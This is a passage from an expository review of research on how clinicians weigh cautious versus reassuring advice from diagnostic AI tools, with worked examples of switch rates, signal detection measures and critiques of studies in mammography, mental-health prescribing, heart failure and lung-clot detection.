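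This kind of double counting can make a clinician look too eager to follow warnings or, equally, too eager to follow reassurances if the repeated evidence points that way.

### Agreement is not the same as switching

Suppose a clinician judges 1,000 cases, sees a tool's advice on each and then makes a final decision. Their first judgement is "don't treat" in 800 cases and "treat" in 200. When the tool agrees with them, they never change their mind.

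| First judgement | Tool's advice | Cases | Clinician switches | Final decision matches advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 760 | 0 | 760 |
| No | Treat | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Treat | No | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Treat | Treat | 150 | 0 | 150 |

The tool recommends treatment in 190 cases, and the final decision matches its advice in 174 (92%). It recommends no treatment in 810 cases, and the final decision matches in 770 (95%). From these figures alone, the clinician appears to follow reassuring advice slightly more readily.

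The switch rates show the opposite pattern. The clinician switched after 24 of the 40 warnings that contradicted their own judgment (60%) and after 10 of the 50 reassurances that did so (20%). Agreement with reassuring advice is high because the clinician had already decided not to treat 760 of those 810 patients. If they had ignored the tool completely, they would still have agreed with 79% of warnings and 94% of reassurances.

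Hospital records often contain only the final decision. For example, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) reports that radiologists agreed with 97% of an AI's negative results for lung clots and 84% of its positive ones. These figures cannot show how often the AI changed a radiologist's mind.

To judge whether the clinician accepted too many warnings, one would need to know how many of the patients had the disease, which the switch rates of 60% and 20% don't show. Suppose the treatment threshold is 10%, and that six of the 40 patients whom the tool flagged against the clinician's judgement (15%) and two of the 50 whom it cleared (4%) had the disease. The flagged group was above the threshold and the cleared group below it, so in both groups, always following the tool would have done less harm than always ignoring it. In that case, the clinician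 may well have followed too few warnings, despite following them three times as often as reassurances.

These are averages, though, and the clinician may have known which warnings to reject. If none of the 16 patients whose warnings they rejected had the disease, the rejections were sound. Disease rates therefore need to be compared separately for advice that clinicians followed and advice they rejected.

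Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build a general method on the switch rate, which they call reliance. They compare a person's rate with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's first answer and the AI's recommendation, and always picks the answer with the better expected result. People over-rely on the AI if their rate is higher than the ideal and under-rely on it if their rate is lower.

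Many researchers count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and every rejection of correct advice as under-reliance. Guo and colleagues object that this can produce contradictions. If people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they have apparently under-relied on it. Yet in several such experiments, most of the loss came from people accepting wrong recommendations, which the usual definition counts as over-reliance. The participants may have been unable to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

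The method divides a person's lost performance into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Both are measured in the payoff of the decision, so following the AI far too often or too seldom causes little loss if its answers are about as good as the person's.

Pooling warnings and reassurances in a single rate, however, can hide a preference for caution. In the 1,000 cases, the clinician switched in 34 of 90 disagreements. Suppose an ideal decision-maker would have switched in 16 of the 40 cases with a warning and 18 of the 50 with a reassurance, also 34 in total. The clinician's overall rate would match the ideal, even though they followed at least eight warnings too many and at least eight reassurances too few. The whole loss would count as discrimination loss. To detect a bias towards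 cautious advice, researchers must calculate the actual and ideal rates separately for warnings and for reassurances.

### Compliance with alarms and reliance on silence

Researchers who study alarms in cockpits and control rooms often make a different distinction, between compliance and reliance, which they take from Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance means acting on an alarm, and reliance means trusting that all is well when there is no alarm. For example, a nurse complies with a sepsis alert system by calling a doctor after an alert, and relies on it by leaving a patient alone because there has been no alert. This sense of reliance is narrower than the one Guo and colleagues measure, which covers switching in either direction.

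Compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, and reliance on the negative predictive value. False alarms should therefore mainly reduce compliance (the "crying wolf" effect), and misses should mainly reduce reliance. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, found signs of both in where people looked while flying a simulated drone. People looked less at the ground they were supposed to be watching when the aid often missed faults, and were slower to look at the instruments after an alarm when it often gave false alarms.

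A later experiment found that false alarms also make people trust an alarm less when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching for failures on a hard-to-read gauge. Failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and another had an alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm detected every failure but also sounded falsely 32 times. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

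Students whose alarm often gave false alerts took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a genuine one, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect alarm. They also steered worse while the alarm was silent, probably because they kept checking the gauge even though their alarm never missed a failure. Misses did less harm, since students whose alarm often missed failures responded to its alerts as quickly as those with the perfect alarm, although they steered worse.

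Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people may come to see the whole system as unreliable instead of distinguishing between its two kinds of error. Similarly, frequent false alarms from a diagnostic tool tuned for caution might lead clinicians to distrust its reassurances, although those are its most reliable advice. The experiment is only suggestive here, because each group had eight students and the alarms were wrong far more often than most hospitals would tolerate.

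Like agreement rates, compliance and reliance don't show whether the automation changed what someone did. A student who pressed the button after an alarm might have noticed the failure anyway, and a nurse who does nothing when there is no alert may never have been worried about the patient. The two measures work best where an alarm first draws someone's attention to a problem. When a clinician has already examined the patient, the switch rate is more informative.

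### Sharper judgement or a lower bar

Advice can help a clinician tell sick patients from healthy ones, or it can just make them readier to call anyone sick. These effects can be measured separately with signal detection theory, a framework for analysing decisions made on uncertain evidence. In the usual version, the strength of the evidence for disease follows a bell curve among healthy patients and a curve of the same shape, further to the right, among sick ones. Discrimination (d′) is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the point on the scale above which the clinician treats, measured from midway between the curves. A negative criterion means the clinician leans towards treatment.

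Both come from the share of sick patients treated (H) and the share of healthy patients treated (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion to its position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease, and a missed case does 9 times as much harm as a false positive (a cost ratio of 9). Without advice, a clinician treats 70 of the sick patients and 180 of the healthy ones. The table compares three ways advice might change those decisions, with harm measured in units of one false positive.

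| | Sick patients treated | Healthy patients treated | d′ | c | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 70 | 180 | 1.37 | 0.16 | 450 |
| Criterion shifts | 84 | 315 | 1.38 | −0.30 | 459 |
| Discrimination improves | 84 | 180 | 1.84 | −0.08 | 324 |
| Clinician accepts every warning and no reassurance | 94 | 324 | 1.91 | −0.60 | 378 |

If a study reported only that advice raised the clinician's sensitivity from 70% to 84%, readers could not tell the second row from the third. With a shifted criterion, the clinician finds 14 more sick patients but treats 135 more healthy ones, nearly 10 for each extra sick patient found. The clinician could have done this without a tool by treating patients on weaker evidence.

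A shift in the criterion can be justified. At a cost ratio of 9, the extra false alarms do slightly more harm than the extra detections prevent, but at a ratio of 20 the shift would be clearly worthwhile. If the clinician had previously been too reluctant to treat, advice that lowered their criterion would have corrected an error.

The last row assumes a tool with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and errors independent of the clinician's. If a clinician accepts all its warnings and none of its reassurances, this one-sided acceptance moves their criterion a long way towards treatment. It also improves their discrimination, because the warnings contain information, and the total harm falls from 450 units to 378. Following the tool in every case would reduce the harm further, to 360. One-sided acceptance can therefore be better than having no tool but still lose some of the benefit the tool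 could provide.

Signal detection measures describe a clinician's final decisions but cannot show how the clinician reached them. A clinician might treat more patients after seeing warnings because they now believe the risk is higher, or because they fear having to explain why they overruled the tool. Asking for both a probability estimate and a decision can separate these possibilities. If a doctor who normally treats only above a 10% risk raises their estimate from 4% to 12% after a warning and then treats, the warning has changed their belief. If they treat even though their estimate is still 4%, the warning has lowered their threshold for treatment.

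### What an adequate study needs

A study of whether clinicians give too much weight to cautious advice has to record their first judgement, preferably as a probability. A bare "no" could mean an estimated risk of 9% or 0.1%, and only a clinician who estimated 9% should be easy to persuade. But committing to an answer may make people reluctant to change it. To address this, Agarwal and colleagues had some radiologists read the same 60 cases in four sessions, at least two weeks apart, so that each radiologist judged every case both with and without the AI. Their estimates did not move towards an AI prediction they had seen only in an earlier session, which suggests that the gap was long enough for them to forget it. Studies can also vary the advice at random. *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used randomised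 written cases to test how initial assessments and an AI's output affected the decisions of 420 primary care physicians.

The advice should be equally strong in both directions. A tool meets this condition when its sensitivity equals its specificity, because its LR+ is then 1 divided by its LR−. The clinicians' first estimates should also lie equally far from the threshold on each side, measured in log odds. Otherwise, the shift needed to cross the threshold may be smaller for a warning than for a reassurance. If a real tool's warnings and reassurances differ in strength, researchers can still compare each switch rate with the rate that the tool's likelihood ratios would justify.

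A study also needs many disagreements. Suppose clinicians actually follow 40% of the warnings that contradict their judgment and 30% of the reassurances that contradict it. A study would need about 350 disagreements in each direction to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test. In the invented set of 1,000 cases, the tool contradicted a "no" only 40 times, so researchers would need almost 9,000 cases to get 350 of these disagreements. This is one reason to use written cases chosen to produce disagreement, although clinicians may take more risks when no real patient is involved.

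Both researchers and participants need to know how accurate the tool is on the cases in the study. A clinician who doesn't know how often the tool is wrong can only guess how much weight to give its advice, and a poor guess is a different problem from a fear of missing disease. Agarwal and colleagues gave their radiologists figures on the AI's performance and 50 example cases with its predictions. Most of the conditions had no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five expert radiologists as the correct answer for each case. This is a reasonable substitute, but it could be wrong where experts tend to make the same mistakes.

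Finally, a study needs its participants' cost ratio. Researchers can ask for it directly or infer it from behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues collected a probability and a recommendation from radiologists for each condition, then worked out how high the probability had to be before the radiologists recommended treatment or follow-up. On average, the radiologists acted as if a miss were three times as bad as a false alarm, which implies a threshold of 25%.

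A ratio inferred this way reflects what clinicians do, which may differ from what patients would want. If the radiologists had recommended follow-up partly to avoid blame, that motive would have lowered the inferred threshold and made their caution look justified. The problem is worse if researchers infer the ratio from decisions made with the tool's advice, because the standard for judging clinicians' response to its warnings would then include any overreaction to them. Researchers should infer the ratio from decisions made without advice and check it against the trade-offs that patients say they would accept.

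## Studies in which cautious advice was followed more

Ryan and colleagues' survey of mental health decisions found one of the widest gaps between the two kinds of advice. The researchers recorded a first judgement from 420 American physicians in family or internal medicine, then randomly assigned the advice each one saw.

Every physician read about a fictional 33-year-old woman. In one version she had symptoms of depression, and the decision was whether to prescribe an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant. In the other she had symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and the decision was whether to refer her for a formal assessment. The physicians rated on a five-point scale whether she was a good candidate for the prescription or referral. They then read about an AI tool called MedAssist, saw it recommend for or against that step, and made a yes-or-no decision.

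Two-thirds of the physicians who were at first against treatment (meaning the prescription or the referral) changed their decision when the tool recommended it. Of those who were at first in favour, only about 22% changed when the tool advised against it. Ryan and colleagues published percentages and odds ratios but not the size of each group. The sizes below reproduce their odds ratios and add up to 420:

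| First view | Tool's advice | Physicians | Changed their decision | Said they would have decided differently without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against | Treat | 30 | 20 (66.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |
| Against | Don't treat | 33 | 6 (18.2%) | 2 (6.1%) |
| In favour | Don't treat | 181 | 39 (21.5%) | 48 (26.5%) |
| In favour | Treat | 176 | 8 (4.5%) | 12 (6.8%) |

None of the published odds ratios compares the two groups whose advice conflicted with their first view. The ratio of 9, for example, compares opponents of treatment who were told to treat with opponents who were told not to. Based on the counts in the table, the odds of switching were about 7.3 times as high for opponents told to treat as for supporters told not to (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 16.8). But only 30 physicians were opponents told to treat, so their true switch rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 81%. Kostopoulou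 and colleagues' 2022 study of bowel cancer referrals found a ratio of almost three in the same direction.

### Equal pushes from unequal starting points

Some physicians switched even when the tool agreed with them, so the advice probably did not cause all of the switches. A physician might doubt that the patient was a good candidate for an antidepressant but still prescribe one when the only answers were yes and no. Subtracting the rate of switching when the tool agreed leaves about 48 percentage points for the opponents and 17 for the supporters, a difference of 31 points (confidence interval 9 to 54).

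This subtraction does not isolate the effect of cautious advice, because every physician saw a recommendation. The 48 points are the difference between telling opponents to treat and telling them not to, and the 17 points are the corresponding difference for supporters. Even if both messages were equally persuasive, the figure for opponents could be larger because they held their first view less firmly.

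A simple model shows that this could account for the whole result. Suppose a recommendation to treat multiplied every physician's odds of treating by 2.7, and a recommendation not to treat divided them by 2.7. Suppose also that 40% of the opponents and 90% of the supporters would have chosen treatment without advice. Then 64% of the opponents and 23% of the supporters would switch when the tool contradicted them, and 20% and 4% would switch when it agreed. The actual figures were 67%, 22%, 18% and 5%. In this model, the opponents switch more often only because they were close to undecided.

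Some of the 40% of opponents of treatment who would have chosen it anyway may never have been against it. The survey protocol, *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024), counted physicians who answered "neither disagree nor agree" with those who disagreed, to balance the groups. Ryan and colleagues may have used the same rule in their analysis. If 17 of the 30 opponents who were told to treat were really neutral, and all 17 chose treatment, only three of the 13 real opponents switched, or 23%, about the same as for the supporters. This is an extreme case, but a smaller number of neutral physicians could still account for part of the gap.

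The model fits the data, but this does not prove that the two messages were equally persuasive, because physicians may also have given more weight to the recommendation to treat. To separate these explanations, a study would need a group that decided without advice and a first question that asked for a decision or a probability.

Ryan and colleagues put more weight on comparing opponents and supporters of treatment who were told not to treat. Similar shares changed their decisions, 18% of opponents and 22% of supporters, which the researchers took to mean that physicians were less willing to use advice against treatment. But the opponents who changed went against the tool, while the supporters who changed followed it. Comparing supporters who were given different advice is more informative. Of those told not to treat, 22% switched, compared with 5% of those told to treat, so advice against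 treatment clearly had an effect.

The physicians' own accounts show no asymmetry. About 27% of the opponents who were told to treat said they would have decided differently without the tool, as did about 27% of the supporters who were told not to. At most eight of the 20 opponents who switched to treatment therefore credited the tool. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the others did not notice its influence or did not want to admit it, perhaps because they worried about liability. Physicians who had been undecided may also have felt that the tool had changed nothing.

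These accounts are not very reliable, however. Among the supporters who were told not to treat, 48 said they would have decided differently without the tool, but only 39 had switched.

### Caution, action and certainty

Even if the recommendation to treat was more persuasive, its caution may not have been the reason. Ryan and colleagues paired "treat" with a high-certainty output from the tool and "don't treat" with a low-certainty one. The protocol describes this part of the survey as a test of certainty. Respondents could sensibly give more weight to a more certain prediction without being especially concerned about missed illness.

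In both versions of the case, the option that guarded against missing an illness also required action. Ryan and colleagues mostly explain their finding in terms of action, suggesting that physicians feel compelled to conform when a tool recommends a step. To find out whether caution or action matters, researchers would need a case in which the cautious choice is not to act. For example, the patient could have depression and a history that suggests bipolar disorder, so that an antidepressant might trigger mania. If physicians followed a warning not to prescribe as readily as they followed "treat" in the original survey, that would suggest that caution matters, whereas mostly ignoring the warning would suggest a preference for action.

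The survey also cannot show whether physicians too often followed the recommendation to treat. Ryan and colleagues did not score any decision as right or wrong, so a switch to treatment might have been a mistake or a correction.

### Cheap steps and risky ones

Physicians may also defer to a tool more readily when it recommends a low-risk step, such as a referral, than when it recommends a drug.

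Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, a September preprint, analysed what the same 420 physicians thought of the tool. Those who had the prescription case were less inclined to trust it to give consistent recommendations for all patients or to think its benefits would outweigh its risks. They also said they relied more on their own examination. The differences were small, between 0.15 and 0.21 points on five-point scales.

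These results were exploratory, came from about a dozen outcomes, and were not corrected for multiple tests, as the preprint's main outcomes were. The main outcomes, which covered physicians' confidence in their decisions and whether they thought the tool improved care, did not differ significantly between prescribing and referral. The physicians gave their general opinions of the tool before they saw its recommendation, so those opinions are not specific to cautious advice.

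The results fit the idea that clinicians defer more easily when the cautious step is minor and reversible. If so, a tool that recommends referrals or further tests might be more persuasive than an equally accurate one that recommends drugs. But Ryan and colleagues found that the type of case made no difference to what physicians decided. They had only 30 opponents who were told to treat, divided between the two cases, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

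### When a tool wrongly raises suspicion

Other researchers have deliberately given clinicians wrong advice. If clinicians are more inclined to accept cautious advice, they should follow false alarms more often than equally mistaken reassurances.

In an early experiment of this kind, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, the standard system for describing breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system but which the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

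Wrong suggestions made radiologists much less accurate, especially inexperienced ones. According to Sánchez, the least experienced group chose the correct category for 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for the moderately experienced group, and 82% and 46% for the most experienced group.

Dratsch and colleagues also found that inexperienced radiologists were more likely than experienced ones to follow a suggestion that was too high, meaning that it made the mammogram look more suspicious than it was. This finding compares radiologists with each other, so it does not show that inexperienced radiologists followed suggestions that were too high more readily than suggestions that were too low.

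The same limitation applies to *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries) with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm where there was none. These false marks affected inexperienced readers most. They rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Because the study compared each reader's judgments with and without AI, it is better evidence that the false alarms caused the errors. But these figures cover only false alarms, so they cannot show whether a missing mark would have been just as misleading.

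In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps showing which areas of the image had influenced the AI. The researchers used a real AI system but shifted 30% of its recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists.

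For half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision, and they followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36%). For the other half, they read the mammogram before seeing the recommendation, and they abandoned a correct reading for the wrong advice in 61 of 180 readings (34%). Deciding first therefore gave them little protection. Heatmaps reduced the two rates to 18% and 17%.

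These rates combine all the altered recommendations, so they do not show whether radiologists were more easily persuaded to raise a category than to lower one. Even results split by direction would need careful interpretation, because a shift of one category can have very different consequences. Raising a mammogram from category 3 to 4 usually means a biopsy instead of a follow-up scan, while raising it from 1 to 2 normally changes nothing because both lead to routine screening. Radiologists might therefore resist the first change but give the second little thought.

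A radiologist may also recommend management that doesn't match the BI-RADS category they chose. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists with misleading estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where the trainees chose the correct category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. An experiment that recorded only categories would miss this effect on management decisions, which determine the patient's care.

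### Heart-failure predictions in the emergency department

Some researchers treat the preference for cautious advice as an established fact. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) simulated emergency clinicians who accept an AI prediction only when it is more severe than their own assessment. To justify this rule, they cite earlier work on acute heart failure, a sudden worsening in which the heart cannot pump enough blood. They report that emergency physicians deciding whether to discharge these patients were less likely to use a prediction that was lower than their own estimate of the risk.

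The evidence for this claim is hard to find. Brown and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Collins and colleagues on identifying low-risk heart-failure patients, which is an unlikely source for a finding about which predictions physicians use. The next two studies in the reference list are closer to the subject, but Brown and colleagues never cite them in the text and may have meant to cite all three.

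In one of the two studies, *Barriers and Opportunities Regarding Implementation*, Sax, Sturmer and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight emergency physicians and surveyed 67 about a planned machine-learning tool that would predict a patient's risk of a serious adverse event within 30 days. Some physicians said they would be more comfortable with the tool if it erred on the side of caution, and one already used decision tools to check whether they were "being too blasé". These comments are consistent with what Brown and colleagues report, but they are opinions about a tool that was not yet in use. Sax, Sturmer and colleagues did not compare physicians' responses to predictions above and below their own estimates.

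The other study, by Harrison and colleagues (2023), concerns emergency physicians' tolerance of risk in acute heart failure. Its title describes that tolerance as "higher than previously thought", which gives little reason to think they would reject reassuring predictions.

Physicians in the interviews by Sax and colleagues often wanted help with sending patients home. They thought a tool would be most useful for patients at low or moderate risk. One physician wanted a statement to paste into the notes saying the team felt comfortable discharging the patient. American hospitals admit about 80% of emergency patients with acute heart failure, so a tool has far more opportunities to support a discharge than to prevent one.

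In *Physicians’ Perceptions of Clinical Decision Support to Treat Patients With Heart Failure*, Casey, Reed and colleagues (2023) report similarly mixed views from interviews held after a pilot of the same group's tool. One physician said a "high risk" label would make them think twice about a discharge, and another said it would nudge them towards admission if they were undecided. A third thought people found an exact figure reassuring. Only seven physicians were interviewed, and they may act differently with a patient than they expected to. In an earlier trial that Casey and colleagues mention, an alert showing heart-failure patients' risk of dying within a year changed neither physicians' decisions nor patients' outcomes.

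A study of STRATIFY in seven emergency departments, described in *Study protocol for the design, implementation, and evaluation*, could provide better evidence. The tool identifies heart-failure patients whose risk is low enough that they might safely go home, so it can reduce admissions only if physicians act on its low-risk predictions. If the researchers record physicians' plans before showing them the prediction, they could measure how often a low-risk prediction changes a decision to admit.

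### AI labels that encourage or discourage treatment

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) measured what physicians did when an AI label made treatment look more or less promising, whereas the heart-failure interviews recorded what physicians said they might do with a prediction. Its two experiments recruited 105 and 118 physicians online. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with the same invented disease, chose whether to give each patient a drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. The drug's effectiveness did not actually differ between the two groups.

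In the first experiment, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. Physicians gave it to 89% of patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. In the second, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, but physicians still gave it to 78% of the "high" group and 37% of the "low" group.

Vinas and colleagues tested both "high" and "low" labels but included no unlabelled patients, so their experiments do not show whether the "high" label encouraged treatment, the "low" label discouraged it, or both. If physicians would have treated 85% of unlabelled patients in the first experiment, the "low" label had a much larger effect than the "high" label, but the reverse is true if they would have treated 60%.

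These experiments show that following a discouraging label can harm patients. In the first experiment, going without the drug lowered a patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. If physicians had treated the 30 patients labeled "low" as often as those labeled "high", about five more of the 30 would have recovered.

However, the labels described how well a drug would work, not whether the patient was ill, so they were not quite cautious or reassuring advice. A physician who sees "low sensitivity" might withhold the drug because it seems useless, while still believing the patient needs help. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that physicians may sensibly defer to a system when they know nothing about the disease. But the physicians in these experiments saw the results of their own decisions, and at the end they still rated the drug more effective for patients with the "high"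 label.

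## Studies in which reassurance pulled harder or advice was discounted

Ten experienced mammogram readers in Britain missed many more cancers when an AI tool failed to mark the tumour than when they read without the tool. When the tool wrongly marked healthy tissue, they raised fewer false alarms than they had without it. Readers who preferred cautious advice would be expected to show the opposite pattern.

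Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham ran the experiment and published it in *Radiology* in July 2026. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) summarise the design in *Automation bias in action*. The readers worked for the NHS breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes, then read the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI tool from Lunit. The tool scored suspicious regions out of 100 and marked those that scored at least 10. The researchers chose cases on which the tool often failed. It missed the tumour in 14 of the 40 mammograms with cancer and put false marks on 14 of the 20 without cancer.

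On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (10 cancers found) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it. On the 14 healthy mammograms that the tool falsely marked, median specificity rose from 21% (three women correctly cleared) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports p values of 0.002 for sensitivity and 0.004 for specificity, so neither change is likely to be due to chance.

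### Why a missing mark might mislead more than a false one

An experienced reader can check a marked region and dismiss the mark if the tissue looks normal. A missing mark gives the reader no region to check, so the only protection against it is to search the whole image as thoroughly as before.

The eye tracking gives this explanation some support. When the tool had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 when they read the same images without the tool. When the tool had made a false mark, their fixations averaged 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as attributing the undetected tumours to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". They thought readers had looked at the false marks more quickly and superficially.

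In another eye-tracking experiment, reported in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 screening radiologists from 10 institutions read mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they similarly spent more time looking at the areas it had flagged and less at the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This saves time when the AI has flagged the right area, but a tumour elsewhere in the breast gets less attention.

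The changes in Chen's study were small, though. Readers made about 6% fewer fixations per second on the missed cancers, yet they missed nearly half of the cancers they had found when reading alone. Hall also reports that the readers' search changed only when the tool was wrong. Readers can't know whether a missing mark is a mistake, so if missing marks reduce search, they should also reduce it on healthy mammograms that the tool correctly leaves unmarked. The test set had only six of those, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect.

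Readers may also have looked at a tumour and decided it was harmless because the tool had not marked it. The missing mark would then have changed their judgement of what they saw without making them search less. Separating the two explanations would require counting how often readers looked at the tumours they failed to report.

Researchers found similar effects with computer-aided detection (CAD) programs, which put marks on mammograms long before modern AI. In the 2000s, Alberdi and colleagues found that readers using a CAD program detected fewer of the cancers it had left unmarked than readers working without it. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recalls that CAD was widely used in the United States before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the assumed benefit. Those studies measured overall benefit, so they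 do not show how much trusting unmarked images contributed to this result.

### Weaknesses of the mammography experiment

The false marks had very little chance to mislead readers, because the median reader, reading alone, had already recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women whom the tool would later mark. The tool's cautious advice therefore contradicted that reader's first judgement on only three mammograms, while its missing marks did so on 10. Even if readers had switched every time a false mark contradicted their first judgement, specificity could have fallen by only 21 percentage points.

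All the readers also read alone first and with AI second. If they had become less willing to recall women by the second round, perhaps because they were used to the test, they would have found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms whatever the tool did. By a rough estimate from signal detection theory, a shift in their recall criterion large enough to account for the whole rise in specificity would, by itself, cut sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about 52%. The missing marks would then have to explain only the remaining 13 points of the fall. Such a shift could also have hidden a real tendency to follow the false marks. A control group that read the mammograms twice without AI would have shown whether the readers' criterion shifted between rounds.

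Some of the false marks may even have reassured readers. AuntMinnie describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which the tool made three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the 10 readers would have recalled her when reading alone, but only two with the tool. The researchers counted these marks as false alarms because they reached the cut-off of 10. A reader already worried about the mammogram could reasonably have taken a score of 35 to mean there was little to worry about.

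The choice of cases matters too. If the 14 missed cancers are counted as unmarked mammograms, the tool left 20 mammograms unmarked, and 14 of them were from women with cancer. It left mammograms unmarked slightly more often for women with cancer (35%) than for those without (30%), so the lack of a mark in this test was no reason for reassurance. It would be in ordinary screening, where cancer is much rarer. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, as putting the prevalence of breast cancer in North American screening at about 0.4%. At that prevalence, if a tool missed a third of cancers and left half of healthy women's mammograms unmarked, only about three of every 1,000 unmarked mammograms would be from women with cancer. Readers who trusted the lack of a mark in the test may have been following a habit that is usually right in the clinic.

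The rarity of cancer could also make ordinary screening worse than the test. Wolfe points out that people miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. Readers who expect almost every mammogram to be normal may stop searching an unmarked image sooner than readers in a test where two-thirds of the women have cancer.

The study was a pilot that tested one company's software with 10 readers who had little experience of using AI. It is reasonable evidence that missing marks can mislead experienced readers, but weak evidence that false marks can't. The researchers advised developers to prioritize avoiding misses because readers may dismiss false marks, so their advice depends partly on the weaker evidence.

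A tool can greatly reduce readers' sensitivity on the cancers it misses without doing harm overall. If a tool misses 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity on those falls by 32 points, a gain of about four points on the other 90% would make up for the loss. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 105,934 women in which screening with AI support had a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two humans. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial compared whole screening systems, so it can't show how individual radiologists responded to a missing mark, but any harm from missing marks did not outweigh the benefits.

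### Agreement with an AI that looks for lung clots

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 117,063 scans of real patients that 389 radiologists had read for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The scans came from eight sites in one academic health system, which introduced an AI tool between August 2019 and July 2022. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with a heat map of the suspicious area. Otherwise, the radiologist saw a grey indicator.

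Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take the agreement rates of 97% for negative results and 84% for positive ones as evidence that radiologists accept negative results more readily. AI results were available for 53,880 scans, and for every 10,000 of these, the decisions looked like this:

| | Radiologist found a clot | Radiologist found no clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI found a clot | 892 | 174 | 1,066 |
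| AI found no clot | 157 | 8,777 | 8,934 |
| Total | 1,049 | 8,951 | 10,000 |

These counts give agreement rates of 84% for positive results and 98% for negative ones. The published rate for negative results is 97% because the researchers averaged across radiologists, weighting each equally regardless of how many scans they had read.

Judging whether such rates show a preference for reassurance requires knowing how often the AI was right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which similar tools had a pooled sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86%. If 10% of patients had a clot, such a tool would be right in 41% of its positive results and 98.5% of its negative ones. Radiologists who agreed with 84% of the positives would then be accepting many false alarms, although they agreed with the negatives even more often.

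However, the pooled figures cannot describe this tool, because they imply that it would flag 21% of scans and it flagged less than 11%. If its sensitivity was the pooled 88% and 10% of patients had a clot, its specificity must have been about 98%. It would then have been right in 83% of its positive results and 98.7% of its negative ones, which are almost exactly the rates at which radiologists agreed with it. Radiologists who ignored the AI and always reached the correct diagnosis would have produced the same gap in agreement between positive and negative results.

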